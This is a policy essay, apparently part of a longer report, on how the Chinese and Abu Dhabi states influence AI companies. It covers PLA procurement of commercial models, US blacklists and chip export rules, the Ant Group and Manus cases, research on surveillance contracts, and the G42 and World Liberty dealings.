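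The label "nontraditional vendor" can also obscure a company's ties to the state. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded one such vendor, Sichuan Tengden, in 2016, and two provincial-level governments soon invested in it. Tengden then sold the PLA's Rocket Force an armed drone, the TB-001, which has flown surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan. This was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapons system. Tengden may be a private firm that broke into a closed market, or the state may have paid one of its own engineers to start a formally separate company.

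The 2,090 notices with a stated value total $535.5 million over two years, a small sum compared with the several hundred billion dollars China spends on its military each year. The notices exclude classified contracts, which likely include much of the most important work. The market seems to be growing, since the PLA published 1,249 of these notices between May and December 2024, a fifth more than in the same months of 2023.

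A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examines thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years, concentrating on command, communications, intelligence and targeting. Many of the requests set short deadlines, which allow the PLA to test ideas quickly and cheaply. These deadlines probably favour small firms that can adapt an existing product over state conglomerates that would have to develop one.

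### DeepSeek, Qwen and other commercial models

The contract notices end just before DeepSeek became internationally known in January 2025. Later records include the names of the main Chinese language models. In November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation that drew on these later records. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes its findings.

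In October 2024 the Chinese military sought Zhipu's GLM models for an office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A project in May named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax, to run on an internal network without internet access. In July the military asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records, and for DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" at a cyber training range. These procurement notices show only an intention to buy, and the committees did not identify any real operation that had relied on DeepSeek.

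The notices are also poor evidence of fusion, because these model families have open weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so the PLA needs no contract with the developer or help from it. Airbnb runs a customised version of Qwen for customer support and told the committees that it had never paid a Chinese developer. A company that publishes its weights can't in practice refuse any particular user. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had even trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This doesn't show that either company has merged with the Chinese state.

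Direct contact between a developer and the military would be better evidence. The committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. From these visits they inferred, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu had a line of communication with the unit. They did not say what the visitors discussed, so it is not known whether the unit was giving orders, looking to buy software or hearing a sales pitch.

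### Could a Chinese AI company refuse?

The House Homeland Security Committee believes Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". Its report cites the state investment funds, state shareholders and subsidised computing that keep loss-making developers in business. People who hold this view think it matters little who wins which contract, because the party can influence a company through its internal party committee, licences and lenders. An executive would therefore be foolish to refuse a serious request from the military.

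Sceptics see military-civil fusion as a slogan that has run into familiar obstacles. A company needs security clearance to do classified work, and the state arms makers already have it. McFaul and colleagues accept that private firms still face high barriers and that the state groups remain shielded from competition, especially in major weapons. They also say it is unclear whether the policy caused private firms' success, since China's civilian technology sector was growing fast anyway. An anonymous employee of a leading Chinese technology company, cited by the Mexican university UDLAP, complained of the military's tight cost controls and long procurement cycles. The quality of bidders also varies. *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (2026) describes a 266-person IT firm from China's coal belt that the PLA banned for a year over falsified bidding documents, an offence the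 article calls common. The PLA would presumably do less business with such firms if it could easily command the country's best engineers.

Many companies want PLA contracts. Margins can be higher than in the crowded civilian market, and a firm that completes a public contract may get access to others that the PLA never advertises. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that during the Iran war in 2026, Chinese firms, some with military links, marketed information on the movements of US forces that they had produced using AI and public data. We can learn little from these willing companies about what would happen to one that was reluctant to work with the military.

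The two sides are partly answering different questions. The sceptics describe how well the military ordinarily gets what it wants from private companies, while their opponents consider what would happen if the state insisted. Separation depends on whether a company can refuse the state and survive, and a government that is bad at buying software can still ruin a company that refuses to sell. The military's reliance on private companies does not show whether they can refuse, because the US military also relies on private companies, as Asia Times points out.

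The best evidence of whether Chinese companies can refuse military work would be a known refusal and a record of what followed. In 2018, after its staff protested, Google announced that it would not renew a Pentagon contract, and it stayed in business. Procurement notices cannot show a similar refusal in China, because a company that chooses not to bid does not appear in them. Evidence of one might come from former employees, leaked letters or court files.

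The robot maker Unitree is probably the closest thing to a test so far. In 2022 it joined five foreign companies in a public pledge not to arm their general-purpose robots. Two years later Chinese state television showed soldiers training with a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like one of Unitree's, and the company said it did not sell to the military. Unitree has prospered since making the pledge, but the pledge may not have kept its robots out of the army, and outsiders don't know whether an official ever asked Unitree to drop it.

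If a leading developer adapted an unreleased model for the PLA at a loss soon after officials visited, that would suggest pressure, while several developers competing for the same profitable job would suggest ordinary selling. The sceptics' case would be weaker if private firms began winning a growing share of large contracts as well as small ones.

The public record shows that many small and medium-sized companies supply the PLA willingly. It contains no good documentary evidence that the PLA has forced a leading AI developer to do so, but this does not show that a developer could refuse. China's laws are broad and its courts are not independent, so a large Chinese AI company seems more likely than not to give in to a direct and determined demand.

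### How the United States responds

The US Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports of American technology to listed organisations, including China's Zhipu and iFlytek. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies", known as the 1260H list after a section of a defence law. Companies on it face no formal sanctions but are barred from future Defense Department contracts, according to Ynet's *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties* (2026). From 2027 the restrictions should also cover listed companies' products that the Pentagon buys through other suppliers.

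The Pentagon's June 2026 update brought this list to 188 companies (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*). The legal definition covers companies that the Chinese military owns or controls, as well as any "military-civil fusion contributor". A contributor can be a company with research ties to China's industry ministry or premises in a military-civil fusion zone, even if it has never sold anything to the military.

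Alibaba told Global Times that it was neither a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy (*Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms*, 2026). It sued the Pentagon over its listing on 23 June, arguing that the Pentagon had given no substantial evidence and had violated Alibaba's rights to due process and free speech, according to Dang's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist* (2026), published in a newspaper that Alibaba owns. A new law also stopped the Pentagon from dealing with any company that lobbied for a listed one, so Alibaba lost dozens of lobbyists. In October a federal judge in California ordered the government to stop enforcing that ban in Alibaba's case, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026). The order did not settle whether Alibaba belongs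 on the list. In earlier challenges, the phone maker Xiaomi was removed from a predecessor of the list in 2021 after a judge found the evidence thin, while the drone maker DJI lost its case in 2025.

The US government has also acted against particular models. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security said that federal civilian agencies should remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with other suppliers' products built on them. SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports the decision and Beijing's objection to it.

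The PLA has sought American-designed chips and used language models trained on them, and CSET concludes that looser export controls on advanced chips would help it modernise. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China has asked for tighter rules on one such chip, Nvidia's H200. The argument for controls holds whether or not Chinese companies obey the military, because the PLA can use a model that a purely civilian laboratory trains on American chips if the laboratory publishes the weights. For the same reason, a rule that allows sales to civilian buyers but forbids them to military ones gives little protection when the buyer releases its models openly.

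Lists of companies, by contrast, can change how the companies behave, but only if avoiding military work makes a listing less likely. Suppose a Chinese company could earn $5 million from military work and would lose $40 million of foreign business if Washington listed it. If the risk of a listing is 10% for companies that avoid such work and 60% for those that take it, taking the work adds 50 percentage points of risk, or an expected loss of $20 million, and the company should decline. If the risk is 60% either way, the work adds no expected loss and the company should accept. Unitree made its pledge in 2022, but the Pentagon still listed it in June 2026.

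There is little evidence that being put on the US Entity List has pushed companies towards the PLA. iFlytek was listed in 2019, and iFlytek Digital, which it sold in 2021 to a group that included its own executives, became the most successful private vendor in the CSET study. But iFlytek had already worked on state surveillance before it was listed. The military asked for Zhipu's models in October 2024, three months before the Commerce Department listed the company. The vast majority of private vendors in the study were not under US sanctions when they bid, so subsidies and profits at home must explain most of their interest.

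The danger is greater for companies like Alibaba that still have a lot of foreign business to lose. Sam Bresnick, one of the study's researchers, told an interviewer in remarks published by CSET that there was momentum in Washington towards "the sledgehammer approach because it's easy". A narrower approach would take more work. The Pentagon would have to list companies on evidence of actual military business, some of which is in the PLA's published notices, and remove them when they could show they had stopped.

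## The Chinese party-state and private technology companies

Few of China's big technology companies depend on military work, but all depend on the party-state (the Communist Party and the government it runs). Private founders built most of these companies and many still run them, so different people formally hold economic and political power. But the party-state has several ways to influence what the owners do, and it has used most of them on AI companies.

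### The instruments

The party's constitution requires a branch in any workplace with three or more party members, and company law requires firms to support the branch's activities. The party reported branches in 73% of private firms at the end of 2017, though surveys of owners have given lower figures. In a state-owned company, the party committee must discuss major decisions before the board takes them. A committee in a private company has no such right, and its secretary is often one of the firm's managers, so it may normally do little more than organise study sessions. It matters more when the company is in trouble. In April 2018, for example, regulators shut a popular joke app that belonged to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology promising to strengthen party work and to raise the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

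Golden shares are small stakes that give the state a say in how a company is run. In 2021, a fund connected to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese unit. AsiaFundManagers reports that the stake came with the right to name one of the unit's three directors. The new director, Wu Shugang, a party member, gained a say in strategy, acquisitions and the use of profits, and some control over content. In January 2023, the regulator's fund took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. According to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023), the aim was tighter control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser. In 2016, China's media regulator had advised state investors to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content.

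Most state shareholdings in technology companies are not golden shares. The same internet fund had invested in more than 40 firms by 2022, including the facial-recognition company SenseTime, but Oman Observer's *China's golden tech grab* identifies board seats at only two of them, ByteDance and Weibo. Golden shares are not unique to China, since the US government took one in US Steel in 2025.

Government guidance funds invest in industries the state favours. A ministry or city puts in public capital, raises more from state companies, banks and private investors, and hires managers to buy shares. In 2020, when the electric-car maker NIO was close to running out of cash, investors controlled by the city of Hefei put in 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in return for 24% of its Chinese business. NIO agreed to base that business in Hefei. The national chip fund, or Big Fund, raised 139 billion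 yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, and a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025. Anti-corruption investigators detained several of the people who ran the Big Fund in 2022. A founder who expects to need more state money has a reason to keep officials happy even if they never ask for anything.

Officials also decide when to enforce the law. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly after the internet regulator had suggested it wait. Two days later the regulator opened a security review, and that weekend it ordered app stores to remove Didi. A year later it fined the company 8 billion yuan for breaches of data law, some of which went back to 2015. The breaches may well have been real, but Didi's competitors also collected a great deal of data, and every other company could infer from the timing that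 the listing had annoyed the regulator.

The state can also stop people and technology from leaving. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled exports, so ByteDance needed a licence to sell TikTok's algorithm. Press reports in early 2025 said that officials had advised leading AI researchers and executives not to visit the United States, and that some staff at DeepSeek had handed in their passports.

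### Ant Group

Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, runs the payment app Alipay. By 2020 it was also arranging about 2.1 trillion yuan of loans to consumers and small businesses. Ant kept only about 2% of these loans on its own books, while the rest were funded by banks or sold to investors. Ant was preparing to sell at least $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. The offering would have been the largest to that date and would have valued the company at more than $300 billion.

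On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, gave a speech to a financial conference in Shanghai attended by senior officials. He said that Chinese banks lent like pawnshops and that regulators were holding back innovation. On 2 November four regulators summoned him and two Ant executives. The same day they published draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Ant had been funding about 2%. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's share offering. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping had made the decision himself.

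Ma then disappeared from public view for almost three months. No public evidence shows that he was detained, though some accounts say he was. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, for barring merchants from selling on rival sites. Ant agreed to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision and to move its consumer lending into a separate, licensed company. A firm controlled by the Hangzhou city government later agreed to buy 10% of that company.

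In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma would give up control, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50% to about 6%. Regulators fined Ant a further 7.1 billion yuan that July. Ant then offered to buy back some of its shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of its 2020 valuation.

The regulators had a serious case, although Ma's treatment looks like punishment for a speech. A lender that passes on nearly all its loans has little reason to care whether borrowers repay, a problem that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis in the United States. Officials had also been working on rules for companies like Ant before Ma spoke. The timing is harder to defend. The securities regulator had approved the offering less than two weeks before the suspension, so investors could not have predicted the result from any published rule. The 30% requirement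 could count as regulation by Hayek's standard, but whichever motive came first, the way officials imposed it gave every other founder a reason to keep quiet.

### From the 2025 meeting to DeepSeek and Manus

China's economy weakened after 2021, and officials became friendlier to private business. On 17 February 2025 Xi held a televised meeting with leading entrepreneurs, including Jack Ma, Tencent's Pony Ma, Unitree's Wang Xingxing and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Xi told them it was a good time for private companies to show what they could do. Investors studied the guest list for signs of favour, and Baidu's shares fell when its founder was not on it. A law to promote the private economy took effect that May. It promises private firms equal treatment and requires them to accept the party's leadership.

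DeepSeek had grown without outside investors because Liang funded it from his hedge fund. It first raised outside money in June 2026, at a valuation of more than $50 billion, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). Liang put in the largest share himself and kept control, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). A second round followed in October. *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, retells the details obtained by The Information.

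| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | about 50bn yuan | 105.5bn yuan |
| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |
| State investors' money | about 1bn yuan | about 28bn yuan |
| of which the national AI fund | 1bn yuan | 1bn yuan |
| Tencent | 10bn yuan | 10bn yuan |
| The battery maker CATL and its chairman | 5bn yuan | 10bn yuan |

The national AI fund seems to have been almost the only state investor in the first round, and its billion yuan would have bought at most about 0.3% of the company. The new state money came mainly from groups such as China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life, which put in between 2 and 8 billion yuan each. These are shares of the money raised, not of DeepSeek itself, and none of the reports mentions a golden share. Liang could probably outvote the state investors easily. The increase in state money matters more as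 a sign of how DeepSeek may pay for its next models, since the rising price of advanced Nvidia chips led it to double its fundraising target partway through the second round.

The founders of Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports, tried to move their company out of China. The company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan and launched Manus in March 2025. After the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round, Butterfly Effect closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) explains that the move also got the company around American limits on investment in Chinese AI. Meta bought the company in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

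Chinese officials began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus almost immediately. Meta said the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had told two of the founders not to leave China during the review. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the sale on national security grounds. By June Meta had cut its data and operating links with Manus (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). In August Manus told users it would delete some data created since the purchase. The founders are back in charge. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talk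 of Tencent becoming the largest shareholder.

Many governments block foreign purchases of sensitive companies, and the United States does so regularly. The Manus case differs because the company had already moved its headquarters and most of its business abroad. After Manus, a Chinese AI founder has to assume that moving a company to Singapore does not put it beyond Beijing's reach, at least while the founders still travel to China. Founders therefore may not be able to escape state power by leaving, the way Hayek said people can escape private power by going to someone else.

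### What suppliers gain from police contracts

The state restrains technology companies, but police purchases of facial recognition show how the two can also strengthen each other. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines three sets of records: news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020; almost three million government contracts; and the software that 7,837 facial-recognition companies had registered with the industry ministry. About 28,000 of the contracts were between these companies and the police or other security bodies.

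They first found that unrest leads the police to buy more facial recognition, mostly in the following quarter. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations. Something else, such as rapid growth, might cause both, so the researchers also estimated the effect using only the unrest they could predict from the weather, which affects whether people protest on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

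It is harder to test whether the technology reduces unrest, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that favours unrest led to less of it where police had already acquired more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. When they measured facial recognition and surveillance cameras together, the reduction was more than half. AI contracts with other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect. I find this the least secure of their results, since the main estimate is significant at the usual 5% level in only two of four versions and at 10% in the others.

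Finally, the researchers found that companies that won a first police contract just after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, and the companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Police contracts increased commercial output by about 5.5 products more than other government contracts in the same places did. That gap falls to about two products, and is no longer statistically significant, when the researchers adjust for the size of the company and the contract. They argue that this adjustment goes too far, because the money is one of the ways a contract helps. The gap is also smaller, but still statistically significant, when they use unrest predicted from the weather.

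The state may also help companies by giving them access to data. A company that runs a city's police system can train its software on street footage that no shop could collect. To isolate this effect, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) compared companies that all had police contracts. Some got their first contract from a prefecture with more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and the others from a prefecture with fewer. Over three years, the companies with access to more footage released 1.9 more commercial products than the others, equal to 20.2% of their earlier output, and 2.9 more government products, or 51.9%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the contracts.

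Companies with data-poor contracts also released about 5.8 more commercial products over the three years. If that is a fair baseline, the extra data accounts for roughly a quarter of the increase that followed a data-rich contract. The rest could come from money, experience, reputation or growth that would have happened anyway.

Together the two studies describe a loop. Unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition, which helps them contain later unrest. The suppliers use the money and footage to develop better products, which the police can then buy. Nobody has measured whether the improved products make the police more effective. The loop may also slow itself down, because police buy most after unrest and have less reason to buy when a city is quiet. The suppliers gain income but may gain little power to refuse police demands, because 1,095 companies had security contracts and most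 police forces could replace a difficult one.

The data have other limits. Both studies rely on the same contracts and software records, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The number of registered products is weak evidence of their quality. The researchers inferred access to footage from the number of cameras and did not observe anyone handing it over. The program that sorted software by type of customer had a median accuracy of 72%. The contract records end in 2019, before the Ant affair and large language models, which learn mainly from text and would gain much less from street video. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

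### The costs of control, and how companies push back

Control can also discourage the innovation the state wants. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that censorship and political control will keep China at a disadvantage in most kinds of innovation, and that AI is a partial exception because surveillance supplies data. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) warned in an early version of *Data-intensive innovation and the State* that the state's demand for surveillance could draw resources away from other work.

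Events after 2020 fit these warnings, but they had too many possible causes to be sure that the crackdown was responsible. Alibaba's shares lost about four-fifths of their value in the two years after Ma's speech. The Financial Times reported data from the company IT Juzi showing that 51,302 Chinese start-ups were founded in 2018 and 1,202 in 2023. The real fall was surely smaller, because such databases often add young companies only after someone notices them. In these years China also had long Covid lockdowns and a property slump, American interest rates rose, and the US government restricted investment in Chinese technology. The crackdown probably made investors more cautious, but I know of no study that convincingly separates its effect from those of the other causes. DeepSeek's 155 billion yuan suggests that the caution did not last, at least for the most admired companies.

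Chinese companies also bargain with officials, and sometimes win. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules that would have made AI developers responsible for the truth and accuracy of what their chatbots produced, which no developer could guarantee. Companies and academics objected. The final rules, published in July, required only effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted systems not offered to the public.

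Investors forced a quicker retreat that December, when draft rules limiting how video games could encourage spending wiped roughly $80 billion off the value of Tencent and its rival NetEase. Officials promised within days to reconsider, and the draft disappeared from the regulator's website in January. Lindblom's mechanism operated here in a one-party state, since the fall in share prices was enough to make officials retreat without any need for lobbying.

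Some investors also have family ties to the leadership. Boyu Capital, co-founded by a grandson of former president Jiang Zemin, had an indirect stake in Ant, according to The Wall Street Journal. Boyu has now put 3.5 billion yuan into DeepSeek. Such ties may help a company get a licence or a meeting, but they did not save Ant's share offering.

Golden shares can also be part of a bargain. The Oman Observer commentary argues that companies benefit from them because a regulator with a board seat is less likely to cause trouble later. That may be true, but a company that gives up a board seat for this reason accepts that its treatment depends on an official's goodwill.

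### Party-state capitalism and its critics

*Party-state capitalism in China*, by the American political scientists Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, is the best-known general account of this system. It argues that "state capitalism", the usual term for an economy with large state holdings, no longer describes China well, because the party now puts its own political survival ahead of economic development and disciplines private capital as well as owning companies and intervening in markets. Rithmire (2020) identifies three signs of the change: the party-state's expansion into markets, a blending of state and private ownership, and dealings with foreign companies that have become more political. On this account, whether a Chinese company's owner can depart from the party line matters more than who the owner is.

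In a later article, *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash*, Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai add that the blending changes how other governments behave. If foreign officials cannot tell where a Chinese company ends and the state begins, they treat the company as a security risk and restrict its business. The company then depends more on Beijing. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies could have this effect.

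Critics doubt that the system is so new or distinctive. *Scale Is Not a System* points out that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also grew rich under strong bureaucracies that directed credit and chose industries to support. It argues that China differs mainly in scale, speed and organisational depth. Disciplining private capital is not new either, since South Korea's military government arrested leading businessmen in 1961 and later decided which of them could borrow. ProMarket accepts that China's economy increasingly serves the party's dominance, but notes that Brazil, India and Norway also have some features that people call state capitalist.

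The legal scholar Angela Zhang's *High Wire* (2024) describes Chinese regulation as a cycle in which officials leave an industry alone for years, crack down hard when the leadership takes an interest, and relax when the damage becomes obvious. The shift from Ant's suspended offering to the 2025 meeting fits her description better than it fits a steady tightening of control.

The claim that the party puts survival before development is also hard to test, because the party needs growth to survive. The most useful evidence comes from cases where control brings no plausible economic benefit. One example is a board seat that lets an official review a video site's content, which I think the party-state account explains better than rival accounts do. The chip funds and the Manus order are weaker evidence, because a government that cared only about catching up with the United States might have done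 the same.

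## Abu Dhabi: a ruling family that controls the national AI companies

Abu Dhabi is the largest and richest of the seven emirates that make up the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its ruling family, the Al Nahyan, directs the government and the biggest companies, and oil income lets it govern with little tax. The UAE bans political parties, and its parliament only gives advice. Economic and political power are therefore fused in Abu Dhabi, but neither capture nor subordination explains why, because the two were never separate.

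### Who controls what

The ruler of Abu Dhabi, Mohamed bin Zayed, is also president of the UAE. His brother, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, has been the country's national security adviser since 2016. In March 2023, Tahnoon became deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairman of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), the emirate's largest state fund. According to Gulf News, he then also chaired the country's biggest bank and led Royal Group, a private conglomerate.

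Tahnoon bin Zayed also chairs the two main AI companies, according to official pages. The table draws on the Abu Dhabi Media Office, the newspaper Aletihad's report *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s first board meeting of 2026* (2026) and a company statement from ADQ (2025).

| Organisation | What it does | Tahnoon's position | Board meeting he chaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | AI, cloud computing and data centres | Chairman | Year-end 2025 |
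| MGX | Invests in AI companies, chips and data centres | Chairman | February 2026 |
| ADIA | Invests the emirate's oil wealth | Chairman | Third meeting of 2025 |
| ADQ | Held state utilities, ports and other companies | Chairman until January 2026 | 19 December 2025 |

G42's board also includes the heads of two more state funds, Mubadala and L'imad. G42 and Mubadala founded MGX in March 2024.

Tahnoon holds these posts only as long as his brother wants him to. In January 2026 the council that oversees the state funds moved all $263 billion of ADQ's assets into L'imad, according to The Circuit's *L’Imad takes over ADQ in shake-up of Abu Dhabi wealth funds*. L'imad's chairman is the crown prince, the ruler's son and Tahnoon's nephew. Relatives may therefore restrain one another, but this does little for a citizen who disagrees with the whole family.

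### How such a company operates

The U.S. Department of Commerce called G42 the UAE's "national AI champion" in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A national champion is a company that a government favours and protects because it is meant to serve national goals. Most have to lobby for this support, but G42's chairman is a member of the government that grants it.

The ruling family's control of these companies has commercial advantages. State funds can wait many years for a return. A data centre needs land, permits and a lot of electricity, and in Abu Dhabi the same small group of people controls all three. Until January 2026 Tahnoon chaired both G42 and the fund that owned most of TAQA, the main power company. In May 2025 Presidents Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, which G42 is building. By December 2026 its first two buildings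 were complete, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026). They have 200 megawatts of capacity, only 4% of the planned total, but they were finished less than nineteen months after the plans were unveiled. In parts of the United States, a developer can wait longer than that for a grid connection.

The disadvantage is that nobody inside the system can refuse the family. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own minority stakes in G42 and have seats on its board, but they can't outvote the Emirati owners. Foreign companies can take commercial disputes to well-regarded English-style courts in Abu Dhabi's financial zone, but no Emirati court is likely to stop the national security adviser from using a company he chairs. In December 2019 The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered ToTok, a popular messaging app, a spying tool of the Emirati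 government. The Associated Press then found that G42 was the app's registered owner. ToTok's founders denied that it spied on users.

### Microsoft's conditions and the American chips

G42 has accepted conditions from foreigners that nobody in the UAE could have imposed on it. It used to buy equipment from China's Huawei and own shares in Chinese technology companies, and US officials feared that American technology would leak to China through it. By early 2024 G42 had sold the shares and promised to remove the equipment. That April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board. The two companies signed an agreement, drawn up with the US and Emirati governments, that committed G42 to rules on security, exports and the vetting of customers. Reuters reported that Microsoft could enforce these commitments through arbitration in London instead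 of the Emirati courts.

G42's board has since praised a $15.2 billion "strategic investment" by Microsoft. That figure is Microsoft's total planned spending in the UAE from 2023 to 2029, mostly on data centres and running costs, and it includes the original $1.5 billion.

OpenAI joined the campus project in May 2025. G42 is building a 1-gigawatt section called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate. The project depends on American chips, and the US government has allowed more exports in stages. The Biden administration licensed some exports to Microsoft's data centres in the UAE. In May 2025 the Trump administration agreed a framework that, according to Reuters, could let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the first large direct sale to G42, of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips or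 their equivalent.

A rule in July 2026 went much further. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists who may now receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence: Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary decides within 30 days after consulting two other senior officials. Officials also "intend" to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX.

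By Hayek's standard, the rule is closer to privilege than to regulation, because it names the companies that benefit and officials judge later applicants case by case. The government also issued it without asking for public comment, as export control law allows.

G42's permission expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, G42 and Core42 must either "become U.S. companies" or apply again, but the rule does not define that phrase. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. According to Mattone's *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (2026), critics worry that G42 could still rent computing power to Chinese customers. American ownership alone would not prevent that, and inspections and checks on customers would do more.

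Saudi Arabia has a similar company, Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025 and chairs. He is also prime minister and chairs the state fund that owns Humain, so power is even more concentrated there than in Abu Dhabi, where the ruler divides the main posts among his relatives. In November 2025, Humain got the same approval as G42, for up to 35,000 chips. It has invested $3 billion in xAI, which plans to use a 500-megawatt data centre that Humain is building.

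### World Liberty Financial

While the two governments were negotiating over chips, investors linked to Tahnoon were doing business with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family helped found in 2024.

| Date | Business dealings | US decisions on chips for the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Tahnoon-backed company agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million | |
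| 1 May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX will use its stablecoin for a $2 billion investment | |
| 15 May 2025 | | Campus and framework announced |
| November 2025 | | First large direct sale to G42 approved |
| July 2026 | | Licence-free access for G42, favourable review for MGX |

The Wall Street Journal revealed the first deal a year after Eric Trump, the president's son, signed it. World Liberty confirmed the investment to Jaramillo, in *UAE-linked firm bought major stake in Trump family crypto company*. Citing company documents and unnamed sources, the Journal reported that the buyers paid half the money upfront, of which $187 million went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to entities belonging to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the two men who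 signed for the buyers also held senior positions at G42. The buyer was Aryam Investment 1. The Journal found two entities with that name, one in Delaware and one in Abu Dhabi, according to Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman.

The second deal was public from the start. MGX bought a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid with USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. The issuer of a stablecoin invests the dollars behind it and keeps the interest. At 4% a year, $2 billion would earn about $80 million for each year the tokens stayed in use.

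Critics allege that this money helped the UAE get its chips. House Oversight Democrats have asked for a review of whether Tahnoon's stake influenced the licences. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants the commerce secretary to testify about the July rule, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). In October 2026 a shareholder in Circle, which issues a rival stablecoin, sued Trump and World Liberty over the Emirati deals. The shareholder claims that the profits violate the Constitution, which forbids federal officials to take payments from foreign states without the consent of Congress, according to Henderson's *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals* (2026). The plaintiff may struggle to show that Tahnoon's investment company counts as a foreign state. The 49% deal also predates Trump's inauguration by four days, although half the money was still to come.

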